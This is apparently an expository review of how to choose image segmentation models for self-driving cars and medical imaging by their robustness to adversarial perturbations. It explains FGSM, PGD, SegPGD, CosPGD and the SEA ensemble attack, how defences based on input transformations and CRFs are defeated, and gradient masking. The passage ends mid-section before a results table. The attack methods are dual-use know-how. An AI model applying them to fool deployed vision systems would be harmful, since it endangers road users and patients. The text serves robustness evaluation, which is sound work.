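# Choosing image segmentation models for self-driving cars and medical imaging by their robustness to adversarial perturbation

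## Choosing a segmentation model, and what robustness means

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or tumour, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars use it to find the drivable surface and the people near it, and hospitals use it to outline organs and tumours in scans. An engineer building such a system usually finds several models that score about the same on the standard test images, and so has to choose between them by something other than accuracy.

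Different models' scores can be very close. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) lists three models that score 83.3, 84.5 and 84.2 out of 100 on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes photographed from cars. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for 19 model configurations on BraTS, a collection of 1,251 brain-tumour scans, and 17 of those scores are between 90.2 and 91.5.

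Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that when models perform comparably, safety-critical systems should use the one that is inherently most robust to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small change calculated to make the model err. A model is "inherently" robust if it resists such changes after ordinary training, without an added defence. The paper, presented at a conference in 2018, also compares eight architectures. An architecture is the design of a network's layers and connections, as distinct from the weights it learns in training. Whether the proposal is good advice depends on what such a comparison measures, since "robustness" has several meanings.

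### Segmentation models

A segmentation model scores every class on a fixed list for each pixel, then labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. The Cityscapes list has 19 classes. Object detection draws boxes around things, while a segmentation model's pixel map also shows the edge of the road, the lane markings and the outline of a cyclist. According to *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025), this detail helps the planning software lay a path and avoid obstacles.

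Most segmentation models have two parts. The backbone, usually taken from an image classifier, turns the image into a coarse grid of features. The decoder brings that grid back to full resolution and assigns the labels. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) examined ICNet, a light network for real-time use whose backbone shrinks its inputs by a factor of eight. Engineers can put the same decoder on different backbones, and they can pre-train the same backbone on different image collections. A difference between two models may therefore come from the backbone, the decoder or the pre-training. To separate these causes, *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) joined three differently pre-trained backbones to the same decoder.

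The two main families of backbone are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN slides small grids of weights across the image, so each computation draws on a small neighbourhood. A ViT cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. At that size, a 1024 by 1024 pixel image gives 4,096 squares. The ViT's layers then apply self-attention, which updates each square's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all the other squares, so information can cross the whole image in a single layer. Some transformers, such as Swin, restrict attention to local windows. For driving, *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) treats transformers as the new state of the art. In medical imaging, however, Isensee and colleagues found that CNNs outperformed transformers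 when models were trained from scratch on datasets of limited size.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. It hides failures on small classes, and in traffic the small classes are often people. Most researchers therefore report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class they count the true positives TP (pixels of the class with the correct label), the false positives FP (pixels of other classes that wrongly get this label) and the false negatives FN (pixels of the class that get some other label). Then

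IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average of this number over the classes. Researchers usually pool the counts over the whole dataset before they divide, though some average image by image.

If a model labels all 100 pixels of an image as road when 90 are road and 10 are pedestrian, its pixel accuracy is 90%. For road, TP is 90, FP is 10 and FN is 0, so the IoU is 0.90. For pedestrian, TP is 0 and FN is 10, so the IoU is 0. The mIoU is therefore 0.45, far below the pixel accuracy because the model missed every pedestrian pixel. Missing one class lowers the mIoU less when there are more classes. A model that missed every pedestrian in Cityscapes and labelled the other 18 classes almost perfectly would still score close to 0.95.

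### Perturbations and budgets

Bär and colleagues applied an adversarial perturbation to a hand-picked Cityscapes image. It changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people mostly can't see, but it dramatically changed ICNet's segmentation of the street.

To compare models, researchers fix a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget, written ε, which is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every value in the image may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Moving one colour value by 100 steps and moving 10,000 values by one step each both have an ℓ2 size of 100 steps, but their ℓ∞ sizes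 are 100 and 1. Arnab and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets from a quarter of a step to 32 steps. At 8 steps a careful viewer could see the change on a screen, and at 32 it was conspicuous.

Neither norm matches human sight well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any such norm.

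Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these details but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another, and it works to the extent that the two share weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, covers the three under separate headings.

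### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, a list of colour values, and x′ is the attacked image. The symbol y stands for the correct labels and θ for the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse; for segmentation it combines the errors at all the pixels. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss.

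Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny steps do so much harm. Suppose a model adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If a perturbation changes every input by ε, each in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. The effect grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. A full Cityscapes image has 2048 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each, so n is about 6.3 million.

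Real networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can miss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the inventors of FGSM designed it for speed, and that many small steps do better. The standard version with small steps is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in essence as

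xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the size of one step, normally smaller than ε. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. If a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 3, the value can go to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Replacing y with a chosen wrong label and the plus sign with a minus gives a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards that label.

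Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of digits and small objects and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But PGD is still a search, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

Researchers report robustness either as the mIoU on attacked images or as that number divided by the mIoU on clean images. The two measures can rank models differently. A model whose mIoU falls from 80 to 20 under attack keeps 25% of its score, and one that falls from 60 to 18 keeps 30%, so the second has the better ratio but segments attacked images less accurately.

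### Four meanings of robustness

Authors use the word for at least four properties of a model:

- Robustness to small digital perturbations. The attacker edits the image file or the camera signal, changing many pixels slightly. The 2018 proposal concerns this property.
- Robustness to patches. The attacker places a visible pattern, as strong as they like, on part of the scene, for instance a printed poster beside a road. This takes no access to the car's computer.
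- Robustness to ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Nobody picks the damage to hurt the model. Researchers imitate it with synthetic "common corruptions"; *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a survey of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, applies 15 kinds to the segmentation models.
- Robustness to new conditions. The images are sound, but they come from a city, a season, a camera or a hospital that the training data did not cover.

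The last of these already separates the three street-scene models. Kerssies and colleagues trained them on Cityscapes alone, then tested them on BRAVO, a benchmark built from several unfamiliar driving datasets. Their scores fell from 83.3, 84.5 and 84.2 to 69.4, 78.0 and 77.2. The first model had trailed the others by about one point and now trailed by about eight, which is a strong reason not to pick it, even without testing it against attacks. The result is weaker evidence about architecture, because the models also differ in pre-training. The first has a Swin backbone pre-trained on labelled photographs, while the other two have plain vision transformers pre-trained on a much larger scale with DINOv2. Kerssies and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the pre-training.

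### Whether small perturbations matter

Small perturbations might be worth testing even if nobody will ever attack the system, because an attack is an efficient search for failures. A white-box attack looks for the worst image near each ordinary image in a test set, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses attacks as a stand-in for the worst case. Arnab and colleagues also worried that a network might fail on a natural image almost identical to one it had handled correctly. Attacks are a pessimistic stand-in, because camera noise of the same size is far less harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that random noise has no particular direction on average, so its effects on the model largely cancel.

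A model's errors under attack may also result from the features it has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. To show that classifiers rely on features that are both useful and non-robust, they perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. The relabelled set looked completely mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it did well on normal test images with correct labels, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. The finding also explains transfer attacks, since two models trained on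 similar data will learn similar non-robust features.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", samples that exploit no fragile features and seem to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. Both kinds of sample make it harder to rank architectures by robustness. Fragile features come largely from the data, so they may remain when the architecture changes, and retraining the same architecture may move its blind spots.

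Gilmer and colleagues think the security case for studying small perturbations is weak. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. In the common example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to deceive a self-driving car. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over would work every time and take no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They add that a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs is not obviously an improvement. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. He holds that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the errors FGSM finds are predictable enough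 to exploit.

Against this objection, Bär and colleagues point to cars that exchange sensor data by radio, a channel through which someone could insert altered images. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) concedes that critics find the norm-bounded attacker both too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because few could control every pixel, but it still defends this threat model. For a car, the objection still looks stronger than the replies, since anyone who can rewrite the camera signal has little reason to keep the changes small. The case for using perturbations as a diagnostic is stronger. Gilmer and colleagues criticized claims about security and accepted that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. But the diagnostic case needs evidence that models which resist computed perturbations also resist the damage and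 conditions that occur in use, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found at best a loose link with common corruptions.

### What a ranking must satisfy

A ranking of architectures can guide the engineer's choice if it meets four requirements.

1. It should survive stronger measurement. An attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may find a worse image within the same budget. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. A model that leads under FGSM may lose its lead under PGD.

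2. It should hold across datasets and budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 almost all the models in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* fail completely, which leaves little to rank. Datasets can hide differences too. The 17 medical models that lie within 1.3 points of each other on BraTS range from 75.9 to 88.7 on KiTS, a set of kidney-tumour scans.

3. It should concern a relevant threat. If the danger is a printed patch, fog or a new type of scanner, an order measured with small digital perturbations helps only if the order under that danger is similar.

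4. It should carry over to the deployed system. The engineer will probably retrain the chosen model on other images, and in a car its output will join data from radar and lidar (a laser scanner) before the vehicle acts. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* calls it a relatively unexplored question whether a robust model makes the larger system behave safely.

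## The 2018 comparison that ranked architectures under attack

When Arnab and colleagues made their comparison, research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with image classifiers, often on small datasets. They attacked eight segmentation architectures in the same way and measured how much accuracy each retained. Based on the results, they recommended that safety-critical applications prefer, in the short term, networks such as DeepLab v2, which combines a ResNet backbone with processing at several image scales.

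### Models, images and attacks

The eight architectures were FCN8s, SegNet, Dilated-Net, DeepLab v2, PSPNet, CRF-RNN, E-Net and ICNet. E-Net and ICNet are lightweight networks with their own backbones. The others use either VGG-16, a plain chain of 16 layers, or ResNet-101, which has 101 layers and residual connections. A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so the group computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The comparison tested FCN8s and DeepLab v2 with both backbones.

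The study used 346 internet photographs from the Pascal VOC validation set, which has 21 classes, and 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes validation set. It reduced the street scenes to 1024 by 512 pixels because some networks needed too much memory at full size. Only FCN8s with VGG, Dilated-Net and PSPNet were tested on both sets, while DeepLab v2 was tested only on Pascal VOC.

Arnab and colleagues used FGSM and an iterative attack, which is PGD with a step size of one colour level and no random start. They ran untargeted and targeted versions of both, each at eight budgets. The targeted versions push the prediction at each pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The iterative attacks used more steps at larger budgets, with 10 at ε = 8 and 36 at ε = 32.

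The main results give mIoU under attack as a percentage of clean mIoU, and the paper's supplement lists the mIoU itself. These are the supplement's figures for Pascal VOC at ε = 8, in order of clean accuracy:

| Model (backbone) | Clean | FGSM | Iterative, untargeted | Iterative, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet (VGG) | 43.0 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepLab v2, one scale (VGG) | 66.9 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
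| Dilated-Net without context module (VGG) | 67.1 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| FCN8s (VGG) | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN8s (ResNet) | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Dilated-Net (VGG) | 70.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| DeepLab v2, one scale (ResNet) | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepLab v2, multiscale (ResNet) | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet (ResNet) | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

### Backbone and size

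FCN8s gives the best test of the backbone, because its ResNet and VGG versions have almost equal clean scores. Under FGSM the ResNet version scored 32.0 and the VGG version 19.9, and the ResNet version also led under both iterative attacks. DeepLab v2 shows the same pattern, but its ResNet version also had the better clean score. Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks with residual connections are inherently more robust than chain-like ones.

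This comparison cannot isolate the effect of residual connections, since ResNet-101 also has about six times as many layers as VGG-16. Arnab and colleagues cite an automated search for robust classifiers, but the best design it found had both more shortcuts and more depth than its baseline, so either difference could explain the result. They call the effect of residual connections an open research question.

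The pattern also has exceptions. PSPNet has a ResNet-101 backbone, yet it kept only 10% of its clean score under the untargeted iterative attack, the smallest share of any model in the table. Three VGG-based models scored higher than it in absolute terms. At the smallest budget, ε = 0.25, the targeted attacks left the VGG version of FCN8s with 61.5 and the ResNet version with 58.7.

Model size mattered less than earlier work suggested. Mądry and colleagues had found that small classifiers were the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for cars, whose computers often have room only for a light network. On Cityscapes, E-Net, with 1.5 MB of weights, was about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB, though which did better depended on the size of the perturbation. Under FGSM, E-Net kept 58% of its clean score at ε = 1 and Dilated-Net 51%, but at ε = 8 they kept 11% and 21%. Greater accuracy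 did not guarantee robustness. Dilated-Net has an added context module that gathers information from a wider area, which raised its clean score on Cityscapes from 59.0 to 62.3 but slightly lowered the share of that score it kept under attack.

Even at ε = 0.25, the smallest perturbation limit tested, every model lost at least 9% of its score under FGSM. An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file usually could not use such a small perturbation, because it disappears when software rounds the colour values to whole numbers.

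### Multiscale processing

In *DeepLab*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016) designed the multiscale version of DeepLab v2 to recognise objects of different sizes. It shrinks the image to 75% and 50% of its width and height, then runs the network with the same weights on the original and both copies. It enlarges the three score maps to a common size and keeps the highest score at each position. The two copies increase the number of pixels the network processes by about 81%.

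At ε = 8, the single-scale version with a ResNet backbone kept 37.7% of its clean mIoU under FGSM, and the multiscale version kept 53.1%. Under the targeted iterative attack, they kept 15.5% and 21.5%, respectively.

Arnab and colleagues attribute the advantage to convolutional networks not being scale invariant. When an image shrinks, the network's activations change considerably, and a perturbation calculated for one size may no longer have the intended effect. They tested this by calculating perturbations at one scale and measuring their effect at another. The targeted iterative attack on the full-size image left the full-size branch with 15.5% of its score, but the half-size branch kept 96.9% of its score on the same attacked images. A perturbation calculated for the half-size branch did no measurable harm at full size. They also mention printed traffic signs that fooled an object detector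 from half a metre away but not from a metre and a half.

An attacker who knows about the three scales can calculate the gradient through all of them together. The resulting perturbation left the full-size branch with 16.8% and the half-size branch with 20.0%, almost as low as attacks made for each branch alone (15.5% and 18.0%). One small perturbation can do serious damage at every scale, and the multiscale network's remaining advantage is 6 percentage points (21.5% against 15.5%).

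The advantage appears even without multiscale training. Arnab and colleagues took FCN8s with VGG, which had been trained at a single scale, and ran it at three scales at test time. The share it kept rose from 28.9% to 47.8% under FGSM and from 15.3% to 20.0% under the targeted iterative attack. But the gain depends on how the network merges the scales. When they averaged the three score maps of DeepLab v2 instead of taking the maximum, it kept only 16.7% under the targeted iterative attack, barely more than the single-scale version. Under the untargeted iterative attack, averaging did better than the maximum, with 37.7% against 29.2%.

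The same dependence on scale makes perturbations harder to transfer between segmentation models, though *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) overcame much of that difficulty by changing the scale during the attack.

### Random changes to the input

If resizing an image weakens a perturbation, other changes might too. Arnab and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blur, colour jitter and conversion to greyscale, each with a random strength, on the multiscale DeepLab v2. On clean images, these changes lowered the score by at most about 2%. On images that the targeted iterative attack had already altered, they appeared to work very well, and JPEG compression raised the mIoU from 15.5 to 47.7.

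That attack had ignored the transformation. Arnab and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows which kind of transformation the system applies but not its random strength. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Their modified attack averages the gradient over the transformations:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign( E[ ∇ₓ L(θ, T(xₜ), y′) ] ) )

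T is a randomly drawn transformation, y′ is the least likely class, and E is an average, which they estimated from ten draws per move. Averaging tends to cancel out directions that help under only one draw and keep those that help under most. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. The attack therefore compresses the image when it runs the network forwards, but calculates the gradient as if compression changed nothing.

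| Transformation | mIoU, attack ignores it | mIoU, attack averages over it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Colour jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |

Without any transformation, the ordinary attack left the network with 15.5, so the real gain was at most about four points. Keeping the choice of transformation secret would help only sometimes. An attack built for JPEG compression left the network with 50.0 when the system used greyscale, but an attack built for greyscale left it with only 17.4 when the system used JPEG compression and 22.4 when it used blur.

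Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the same averaging against defended classifiers. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

### How a conditional random field seemed to help

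A conditional random field (CRF) refines a segmentation by taking pairs of pixels into account. The one in DeepLab v2 gives every complete labelling x of the image an energy, and the best labelling has the lowest:

E(x) = Σᵢ −log P(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to label xᵢ at pixel i, so the first sum penalises labels that the network finds unlikely. The second sum runs over all pairs of pixels. Its term θ is zero if the two pixels have the same label. If their labels differ, the penalty is

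w₁ · exp(−d²/2σ₁² − c²/2σ₂²) + w₂ · exp(−d²/2σ₃²)

where d is the distance between the pixels and c the difference between their colours. The penalty is largest for neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the CRF removes stray specks and moves the boundaries of the labels towards visible edges. The weights w and widths σ control how strongly and how widely it smooths.

Finding the best labelling exactly would be slow, so mean-field inference approximates it. It starts with the network's probabilities and repeatedly updates each pixel's from those of the other pixels. Chen and colleagues ran this as a separate step after the network. Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the updates into layers so that engineers could train the network and CRF together. CRF-RNN is FCN8s with these layers at the end.

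Arnab and colleagues suspected that a CRF would resist attacks, because perturbations look like fine noise and a CRF has a smoothing effect. CRF-RNN was clearly more robust than FCN8s under untargeted attacks, but increasing the widths σ, which strengthens the smoothing, did not make it more robust. Robustness rose instead with the confidence of the predictions. The highest class probability at a pixel averaged 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s.

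High confidence weakens an untargeted attack by reducing how much confident pixels contribute to the gradient of the loss. The loss at a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability of the label the attacker wants to remove. Its derivative with respect to that label's score is p − 1, which is −0.048 at a probability of 95.2% and −0.009 at 99.1%, about a fifth as large. This unequal shrinkage matters because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which would stay the same if every pixel's contribution shrank equally. Pixels with nearly certain labels contribute almost nothing, so the direction of the attack depends mainly on the few uncertain pixels, which were already the easiest to change.

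This is gradient masking: the gradient no longer points towards adversarial examples, although they still exist within the budget. Two experiments exposed it.

- Targeted attacks use the loss −log q, where q is the probability of the least likely class. Since q is close to zero, the derivative q − 1 is close to −1 however confident the network is, and the attacker gets a strong signal. Under these attacks CRF-RNN and FCN8s performed almost identically.
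- Arnab and colleagues also calculated FGSM perturbations on FCN8s, without the CRF, and used them against CRF-RNN. These did more damage than perturbations calculated on CRF-RNN itself.

The second result is a warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. An attacker with full access to the model can do everything an attacker without it can, so if the transferred attack does better, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends transfer attacks as a routine check for this reason. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that passing such checks does not rule out gradient masking.

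DeepLab v2 with a CRF as a separate final step behaved the same way, so joint training was not the cause. The paper's measurements and Arnab and colleagues' conference poster both show that CRFs give some robustness to untargeted attacks. One sentence in the paper's discussion states that they give none, but "untargeted" there is probably a mistake for "targeted". The CRF did improve accuracy on clean images, which was its purpose, but later networks did not need it. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) reported in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* that DeepLabv3 beat its predecessors without a CRF.

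### How well the figures supported DeepLab v2

The 2018 evidence made DeepLab v2 a reasonable choice on Pascal VOC. The supplement covers 32 combinations of attack and budget, and the multiscale version had the highest mIoU in 25 of them. FCN8s with ResNet led in five and PSPNet in two. Multiscale DeepLab v2 was also only two points less accurate than PSPNet on clean images.

Multiscale DeepLab v2 fell behind FCN8s with ResNet under the targeted iterative attack, which Arnab and colleagues described as the most powerful in their experiments. At ε = 8, FCN8s kept 26.4% of its clean score and DeepLab kept 21.5%, and FCN8s stayed ahead at ε = 16 and 32. The absolute scores at ε = 8 were 18.2 and 15.5, too low for either model to be usable in a car.

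For driving, the bigger gap is that the study did not test DeepLab v2 on the Cityscapes street scenes. PSPNet was the only model with a ResNet-101 backbone in those tests, and it was usually the most robust as well as the most accurate. The study includes no medical images, although its introduction names medical diagnosis as one of the applications at risk.

Any difference in robustness between DeepLab v2 and PSPNet could also have several causes. The two models differ in their decoders and in the number of scales they use. For Pascal VOC, Arnab and colleagues also had to retrain PSPNet because the published version had been trained on the validation images. They processed one image at a time instead of the 16 its designers used, and their version scored 79.0 on the official test set, compared with 85.4 for the original. The tables also give results for only one set of weights per model,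 so they don't show how much retraining the same architecture would change the scores. The comparisons between one scale and three, and between the two backbones of FCN8s, are more informative because fewer things change at once.

The iterative attacks used few moves. At ε = 8 they made ten moves of one colour level each, so a value needed eight to reach the edge of the budget, leaving two for corrections. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 moves. At ε = 1 the untargeted version made two moves, each as large as the whole budget, so the second could only leave a value in place or return it to where it started. Eight of the nine models in the first table scored higher under this attack than under plain FGSM. On Cityscapes, too, FGSM's single step sometimes lowered scores more than the iterative attacks did. At ε = 16 it reduced PSPNet to 2.8, while the iterative attacks reduced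 it only to 5.7 and 11.5. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset was responsible. Athalye and colleagues' list suggests a simpler explanation, that the iterative search was getting stuck.

The paper includes stronger attacks on DeepLab v2 than those it used for its ranking. Perturbations averaged over JPEG compression reduced the multiscale network to 11.6 even when it applied no compression, compared with 15.5 for the ordinary attack. The 11.6 is 15.7% of the network's clean score, while the single-scale version fell to 9.6% under a perturbation transferred from the network that averages its three scales. The multiscale version still leads, but both are less robust than the headline figures indicate.

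A later defence for classifiers gives another reason for caution about multiscale robustness. It shows the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it classified 62% of attacked images correctly under a widely used test suite. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking, caused partly by the rule for combining predictions. They calculated their attack on a version that used a plain average instead, and averaged the gradient over the random noise. This attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 11%. DeepLab v2 has no such noise and a simpler rule, so the result does not apply to it directly, but it shows how much apparent robustness can come from the way a network merges its scales.

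*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) still cites the 2018 findings on the advantages of residual connections and multiscale processing. Later surveys cover newer architectures, and later attacks are much stronger. *SegPGD* (2022), by Gu, Zhao, Torr and colleagues, reduced ordinarily trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 models to almost zero mIoU on Cityscapes at the same perturbation budget of 8.

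## Stronger attacks and what they do to the rankings

The 2018 figures helped create the belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than image classifiers. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls this belief mistaken and blames attacks carried over almost unchanged from classification. Since 2022, several groups have built attacks specifically for segmentation. These reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained models to almost zero at perturbation budgets well below 8/255, leaving little difference by which to rank them.

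### Why the usual loss wastes effort

An attack on a segmentation model has to change a decision for every pixel, which means more than 100,000 at once, and about two million on a full-size Cityscapes image, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one. PGD normally sums the cross-entropy loss over all the pixels. The loss for each pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the pixel's correct class.

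The pixels that influence the gradient most are those the attack has already misclassified, a problem that Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. A pixel's weight is 1 − p, the same factor that weakened untargeted attacks on CRF-RNN, so a correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, while a wrongly labelled pixel with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.99. If a tenth of the pixels have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0.9, the misclassified tenth has more total weight than the rest.

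The loss is just as misleading. Lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 at an already misclassified pixel adds 4.6 to the total loss without changing the label, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 at a correctly classified pixel adds only 0.8 and may well change the label.

PGD can still succeed if it runs long enough. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) attacked an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of about 8/255. Its mIoU fell from 74.6 to 2.1 after six iterations and to 0.64 after 120. At the same budget, Gu and colleagues found that single-step FGSM reduced their PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 43.8, while PGD reduced it to 1.0 after ten iterations and 0.3 after 100. On Pascal VOC, the corresponding figures were 36.8, 5.2 and 3.4. Testing only with FGSM can therefore suggest that a model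 keeps half its accuracy under attack, even if a longer PGD attack would leave it with almost none.

### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the loss into two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels)

Setting λ to zero would make the attack target only pixels that are still classified correctly, as the earlier Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) attack does. But misclassified pixels can return to their correct labels within a few iterations if the attack ignores them. SegPGD therefore increases λ during the attack. At iteration t of T, it uses λ = (t − 1)/(2T), which starts at zero and rises to almost one half. Early iterations focus on pixels that are still correct, and the last ones weight both groups nearly equally, which helps keep the other pixels misclassified.

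The same idea strengthens even a single-step attack. When Gu and colleagues applied FGSM to the loss of only the correctly classified pixels, the ordinary PSPNet scored 30.8 instead of 36.8 on Pascal VOC, and 38.5 instead of 43.8 on Cityscapes.

SegPGD counts a pixel as correct whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. *CosPGD* (2023) replaces this abrupt split with a continuous weight. According to Matyasko and colleagues, the weight is the cosine similarity between the model's original and attacked outputs at each pixel. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A pixel whose output has barely moved keeps a large weight, and the weight shrinks as the output turns towards another class. Because the method doesn't need to count pixels as right or wrong, it also works on other pixel-by-pixel tasks.

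### SEA: three losses and a shrinking budget

Croce and colleagues changed the loss, the search and how they combined results. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three 300-iteration attacks, each with a different loss.

- The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from complete certainty in the correct class. Unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit, and its gradient fades to zero as p approaches zero, so badly wrong pixels lose their influence without any explicit rule.
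- Masked cross-entropy counts only the pixels that are still correct. It has the same weakness as DAG, in that pixels can flip back and forth.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images. This version aims at mIoU.

The division follows from an upper bound on IoU. An attacker working one image at a time can't lower pooled mIoU directly, but can lower TP/(TP + FN), the share of a class's pixels that the model labels correctly, which that class's IoU can never exceed. If a dataset contains 1,000 rider pixels and 1,000,000 road pixels, mislabeling one rider pixel lowers the rider bound as much as mislabeling 1,000 road pixels lowers the road bound. The attack should therefore give each rider pixel 1,000 times the weight of a road pixel.

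Croce and colleagues also noticed that the search sometimes got stuck whichever loss it used, although larger perturbation budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero. The gradients were evidently informative, and the search needed a better starting point. SEA therefore spends its first 90 iterations at twice the permitted budget, the next 90 at one and a half times, and the last 120 at the permitted budget. Each time the budget drops, SEA cuts the perturbation back to the new limit. In their tests, this nearly always worked better than 300 iterations at a constant budget or three random restarts of 100.

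For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, it starts with the results of the single best attack, then goes through the images and swaps in another attack's result wherever that lowers the pooled score.

Croce and colleagues tried the attacks on an ordinarily trained model with a UPerNet decoder and a ConvNeXt-T backbone, a modern CNN. On clean Pascal VOC images it had 93.4% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 77.2. This is the mIoU that each attack left:

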